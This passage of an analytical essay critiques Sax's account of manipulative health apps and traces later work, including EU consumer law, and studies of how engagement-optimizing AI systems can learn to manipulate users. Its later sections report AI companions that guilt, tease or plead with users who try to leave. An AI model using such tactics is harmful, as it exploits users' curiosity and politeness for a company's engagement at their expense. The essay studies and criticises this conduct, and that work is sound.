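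The stronger version would also let Sax easily answer the billboard objection, because a billboard is openly an advertisement. He instead answers that apps are more personal, continuous and adaptive than billboards, but that doesn't obviously apply to the MyFitnessPal posts. He doesn't say that the company picked posts for individual readers, and a printed magazine could carry the same disguised advertisements without any optimization. So his best evidence of disguise comes from MyFitnessPal and his best evidence of experiments comes from Headspace, and he doesn't have strong evidence that either app met all four conditions.

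Users may not be entirely fooled, either. In 2018 Sax and two colleagues published a survey of a representative sample of 1,029 Dutch mobile users. Only 29.0% agreed that app developers' main interest was improving users' health, and 42.7% disagreed. People who used health apps were more trusting. They were more likely to agree (38.1% against 26.7% of non-users) and saw less manipulative intent in the apps (3.61 against 4.30 on a seven-point scale). Yet they were also more likely to say that personalized advertisements could influence them better than generic ones (43.9% against 35.5%). App users may be more trusting because they have learned from experience that the apps are fairly harmless, or trusting people may be more likely to install them. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, and it measured only people's opinions about manipulation.

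### Intention and scale

Sax treats intention as the simplest condition, because companies plainly design their apps on purpose. But a company can design an app on purpose without intending to manipulate people with it. He later writes that companies that systematically and indiscriminately optimize for engagement "knowingly introduce and accept the risk" of manipulating users. Accepting a risk is weaker than intending the result, so this charge fits Klenk's account better than Sax's own first condition.

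This affects Sax's inference from an app's design to the manipulation of actual users. He accepts that nobody has been manipulated unless the attempt succeeds. He reasons that when an app has tens of millions of users, we can be reasonably certain that the company will manipulate at least some of them "if the manipulative intent is really there".

An example with invented numbers shows why this is tempting. Suppose an app has 20 million users, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of falling for a manipulative message in a given year. On average, the company would manipulate 200 people a year. If the chances are independent, the probability that it manipulates nobody is about e^−200, which is effectively zero. Even if each user's chance were only 1 in 10 million, the company would have about an 86% chance of manipulating at least one person that year.

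The calculation assumes that the company is trying to manipulate people and that its technique sometimes works. A large audience is not evidence for either assumption. If we think there is a 50% chance that the technique works on nobody, the probability that the company manipulates someone can't be higher than 50%, however many users it has. Also, 200 people out of 20 million is only 0.001%. The same arithmetic would apply to a billboard that 20 million people drive past. Sax's inference is sound, but it shows only that some users are manipulated, and only once he has established that the company intends to manipulate them.

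### Where Sax draws the line

Knowing more about companies' techniques wouldn't be enough to settle the matter, because an app can use the same techniques, and what it learns about a user's biases and insecurities, to support her or to exploit her. In *The ABC of digital health*, for example, Grüning, Beermann and colleagues (2026) advise designers of health apps to show users progress that they can lose, because people are especially averse to losses, but to avoid features that shame them. A streak of smoke-free days might help a user quit smoking, but a streak of days on which she has opened the app might work on her in the same way and mainly help the company sell another year's subscription.

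Sax therefore looks at how a company uses its techniques. He says the potential to empower people quickly turns into a potential to manipulate them when a company pursues engagement "systematically and indiscriminately". He seems to mean that the company organizes the whole app around engagement and seeks more of it from everyone, whether or not it is good for them. If a woman with a history of anorexia started logging her food ten times a day, such a company would count her as one of its best users and keep sending her reminders.

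This test is useful for showing whether a company disregards its users' interests, because we can ask whether the company ever gives up some engagement for a user's sake. But it doesn't test for manipulation as Sax defines it. A company could send everyone the same plain reminder to log lunch, which would be indiscriminate but would hardly exploit or conceal anything.

Sax suggests that health apps should have "something akin to" a duty of care, which European consumer law might impose. A company that collects large amounts of data about its users would have to avoid targeting their health-related weaknesses for commercial ends. Sax points out that it could use the profiles it already builds for targeting to decide whom to leave out. For example, it could stop sending reminders to the woman with anorexia.

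To do this, the company would have to infer from her data that she might have an eating disorder, which is sensitive and easy to get wrong. It could also withhold help from people who would benefit. In the Noom trial, Kim and colleagues found that women who started with lower self-esteem tended to use the app more and to lose more weight. If a company had stopped prompting users with low self-esteem, to avoid exploiting them, it might have stopped helping the women who were losing the most weight.

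## How has later work used the argument, including work on AI systems?

Sax developed the legal side of his argument in *Between Empowerment and Manipulation*, the dissertation he defended in March 2021, less than three months after the article appeared. In its last chapter, he concludes that European consumer law could already deal with apps that manipulate their users, if courts and regulators interpreted some of its main concepts in light of his ethical account.

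### Manipulation in consumer law

He means the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which the EU adopted in 2005. It prohibits misleading practices, such as lying about a product or leaving out information that a buyer needs. It also prohibits aggressive practices, which work through harassment, coercion or undue influence. A blacklist covers practices that are always unfair, and a general clause covers other unfair practices. The directive has no separate category for manipulation.

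Sax finds the Directive's category of undue influence more promising for dealing with manipulation than its category of misleading practices. Manipulators often mislead people, and the second category suits the native advertising on MyFitnessPal's blog, but Sax doesn't think a manipulator has to mislead anyone. The usual remedy, more transparency, also does little for a user who understands what an app is doing and gives in anyway. Under the Directive, a business exerts undue influence if it exploits a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure, in a way that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision. An app company has such a position because it controls the whole digital environment and learns from every visit, and Sax argues that it can exploit this position by targeting users' exploitable characteristics.

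Under the Directive, regulators can also stop an unfair practice without proving that the business intended it, so they avoid the hardest part of Sax's ethical account. Showing "pressure" is more difficult. A message promising better sleep to someone who subscribes tonight may exploit a worry that the app has detected, but calling that pressure is a stretch. Sax's best answer is probably his view that we should judge the ongoing relationship between an app and its user rather than single messages. A company knows far more about someone who has opened its app a hundred times than about a new user, and a long series of well-timed messages could amount to pressure even if no single one does.

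Courts usually apply the Directive by asking how a practice would affect an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. Groups whose age, infirmity or credulity makes them especially vulnerable get extra protection. Sax, his supervisor Natali Helberger and other colleagues have argued that this division doesn't work online. They argue that any consumer can be in a state of "digital vulnerability", because the seller designs the environment, collects data about her and can adapt what she sees. A well-educated forty-year-old who is hard to fool in a shop may still be vulnerable to a seller whose app data show that she buys things when she can't sleep.

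In late 2026 the EU still has no single law on manipulative design. The Directive applies to businesses in general, and the Digital Services Act has prohibited manipulative interfaces on online platforms since 2024. Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques in ways likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act in the last quarter of 2026, meant to deal with manipulative and addictive design.

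### Disadvantaged users

Rossmaier (2022), in *Commercial mHealth Apps and Unjust Value Trade-offs*, argues that health apps can be unjust to people who are already badly off. He cites Sax's dissertation for the claims that companies tie users to their apps by leaving the idea of health vague, and that many apps restrict users' autonomy because they are designed mainly to keep people using them. Rossmaier writes that developers leave health vague intentionally, although Sax had only inferred that motive.

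Rossmaier combines these points with a theory of justice by Madison Powers and Ruth Faden. They hold that a decent life requires enough of six things: health, equal respect, self-determination, personal attachment, personal security, and knowledge and understanding. A health app may require users to give up some of one to get more of another, which Rossmaier calls a value trade-off. People who have plenty of both can bear the loss, but people who already have too little fall further behind, and a loss in one area often leads to losses in others.

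He illustrates this with two invented users. Jenny is 17 and unhappy with her body, partly because of the idealized bodies she sees on social media. She buys a Fitbit, feels guilty whenever she ignores its reminders, and starts to punish herself by eating less. John is 48, lives alone and has type 2 diabetes. He manages it with an app called mySugr and begins sending his doctor data instead of visiting. This may make his illness easier to manage, but he no longer visits one of the few people he talked to.

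Jenny's case is close to Sax's concerns, but John's doesn't depend on engagement or on anyone exploiting him, and a non-profit app could isolate him in the same way. Rossmaier's argument can therefore succeed even if these apps manipulate nobody, so it doesn't support the claim that they do. Rossmaier also accepts that an app can matter a great deal to someone with little other access to care, such as a migrant who doesn't speak the local language. If the gain in health also makes such a person more independent, Rossmaier doesn't consider the trade-off unjust.

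### Who cites Sax?

Rossmaier cites the dissertation but not *Optimization of what?* itself. Four works on closely related problems cite neither: Arora and Razavian's *Ethics of Gamification in Health and Fitness-Tracking* (2021); De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025); and Michael Klenk's *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024) and *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025). Klenk's 2024 piece appeared in the same journal as Sax's article.

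Five reference lists are too few to measure how widely other researchers have used the article, but they contain no evidence that Sax influenced research on AI systems. His argument resembles the work on AI, but the two are better read as separate responses to the same problem.

### Harm that nobody intended

Gamification means using elements of games, such as points, badges and leaderboards, for other purposes. In an earlier framework, Tae Wan Kim and Kevin Werbach treat it as manipulative when it stops players from choosing autonomously and leads them to make choices that serve the provider. Arora and Razavian object that this seems to leave out a user who becomes addicted to collecting badges although nobody intended it. They argue that designers are responsible for some unintended effects, if they should have known better. Similarly, a doctor can't excuse a wrong diagnosis by saying she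 had never heard of the disease if it was her job to know about it.

Arora and Razavian also reviewed 23 empirical papers on gamified health apps. About half reported psychological harms, while only one reported what they call cognitive manipulation. Manipulation may be rare, or it may be hard to detect through user interviews, which many of these studies used. Arora and Razavian point to evidence that people abandon apps that make them feel bad. If that is common, a company that wants to keep its users for years has a selfish reason to avoid some of the harms that worry Sax.

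### How a system can learn to manipulate

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, explained how a machine-learning system can arrive at a manipulative option by itself, whereas in an A/B test people write the options. They could find little research on the subject at the time.

A developer gives the system a reward to maximize, such as viewing time, and training leads the system to do more of whatever earns that reward. If changing the user's mood, habits or beliefs would earn more, Carroll and colleagues say the system has an incentive to change them. One of their examples is a recommender system that draws people into a long series of videos, which they keep watching because they have already spent so much time on it.

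The incentive grows when the system optimizes over a longer period. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one kind of post holds a user for 10 minutes a day and doesn't change her. Another kind holds her for only 8 minutes on the first day but makes her anxious, so she comes back for 12 minutes on every later day. A system that maximizes today's viewing will show her the first kind. Over 30 days, the first kind brings in 300 minutes and the second 356, so a system that maximizes the monthly total will show her the second, even though its objective doesn't mention anxiety.

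An AI system with an incentive to manipulate people won't necessarily do so, since it may have too little data or training to discover how. Carroll and colleagues concluded only that nobody could rule out that AI systems were learning to manipulate people, because there was no agreed definition of manipulation and no reliable way to measure it.

### Companions that won't say goodbye

The research closest to Sax's concern is about AI companions, chatbots that companies market as friends, partners or confidants. These companies earn money mostly from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so they have much the same reason as health app companies to want engagement. De Freitas and colleagues studied what companions do when a user tries to leave.

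They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and long conversations were more likely to contain one. They then audited six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, the language model GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion before sending a farewell. Two people classified the companions' replies.

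In five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) used at least one manipulative tactic. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59.0% for PolyBuzz. The abstract gives 43%, which doesn't match these counts. Some companions complained that the user was leaving too soon, and others hinted that they had something interesting to share. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support users' wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies.

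The audit doesn't show where these replies came from. On Character.ai, the team picked from popular characters that users had created, so a possessive companion may be playing the part a user wrote for it. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics come from developers' instructions or from the models' training, and whether the designers know how common the tactics are. Flourish shows that a companion app can operate without them. But it is one app and differs from the others in several ways, so it can't show that the pursuit of engagement explains why the others use these tactics.

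To find out whether such replies work, the team ran three preregistered experiments. In one, 1,161 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and sent a farewell. The companion answered with a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, and people could then leave or go on chatting for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people only read a short exchange of this kind, with a slightly different neutral reply, and rated how inclined they would be to stop using the app. These are the averages:

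| Companion's reply | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Inclination to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that it is too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The promise of "one more thing" worked best. Readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it made them no more inclined to quit. In the remaining experiment, with 1,160 people, the promise worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

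The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of manipulation, because a neutral goodbye gives people nothing to answer. If a friend mentioned one more thing, almost anyone would ask what it was. A friendly reply that invited an answer without emotional pressure would have been a fairer control. The extra time was also short, and the experiments didn't test whether it harmed anyone.

The finding most useful to Sax's argument is that curiosity and anger helped to explain the extra engagement, but enjoyment didn't. The team also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three quarters of them the user repeated that they were leaving. One person replied "weirdo..." to the companion that grabbed their arm, and a company that counts messages would record that reply as engagement.

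Some of these people clearly saw what the companion was doing and still replied, out of politeness or annoyance. This is a little real evidence for what Sax tried to show with his imaginary data scientist, that seeing through an influence doesn't always stop it from working. But the influence is small if a person only stays another half a minute to object.

### Which of Sax's conditions still apply?

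Three of Sax's four conditions fit companion apps reasonably well if we apply them to the company. The company has its own ends, because longer conversations can bring in more money, though we would still need evidence that it disregards its users' interests. The replies work on exploitable characteristics that nearly everyone has, such as curiosity and politeness. And the companion doesn't tell users that its plea to stay benefits the company.

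The plea may also hide a commercial interest better than native advertising does, because it presents that interest as the companion's own feelings. Klenk argues that generative AI encourages people to experience its output as if someone had meant it, even when they know the system doesn't understand what it produces.

Intention was already hard to establish when software merely picked the best-performing reminder, and generative AI makes it much harder. Klenk points out in his 2024 article that a generative system may also produce the influence itself, and that it may have no intentions or only opaque ones. He imagines a digital health assistant that looks at a user's recent purchases and tells her, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal". On Sax's account, we can't call this manipulation until we find someone who intended it.

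Klenk replaces intention with carelessness, which he now calls indifference, and applies the test to a message's function. A message whose function isn't to show the user reasons can then be manipulative even if nobody planned it. He tentatively suggests comparing what a system said with what it would have said if its aim had been to show the user reasons. An assistant with that aim might have mentioned how much salt was in the meal. This one shamed her instead, which suggests indifference. Klenk admits that his account could make all generative AI manipulative, in which case it wouldn't help distinguish good uses from bad ones.

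Another option is to keep the intention condition but define intention by how a system behaves. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends an effect if we can understand the system as planning how that effect serves its objective. They suggest checking whether the system adapts to keep its influence. An AI companion that began teasing a user's curiosity once guilt stopped working would be a good candidate for intending its influence. Carroll and colleagues stress that this definition implies nothing about whether the system has a mind, and that the designers remain responsible for it.

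This definition would still leave a problem for Sax, who describes a single manipulator who both has an end and picks the means to reach it. In a companion app, the company may have the end while the system finds the means, so all four conditions could hold without any one party meeting them all.

That division is hardest to defend once a company knows what its system is doing. If a company learns from its own data, or from an audit like the one by De Freitas and colleagues, that its companions use guilt to keep people talking, and it changes nothing because engagement is up, it is close to intending the manipulation. If it never checked, the standard that Arora and Razavian apply to designers, that they should have known, fits better.
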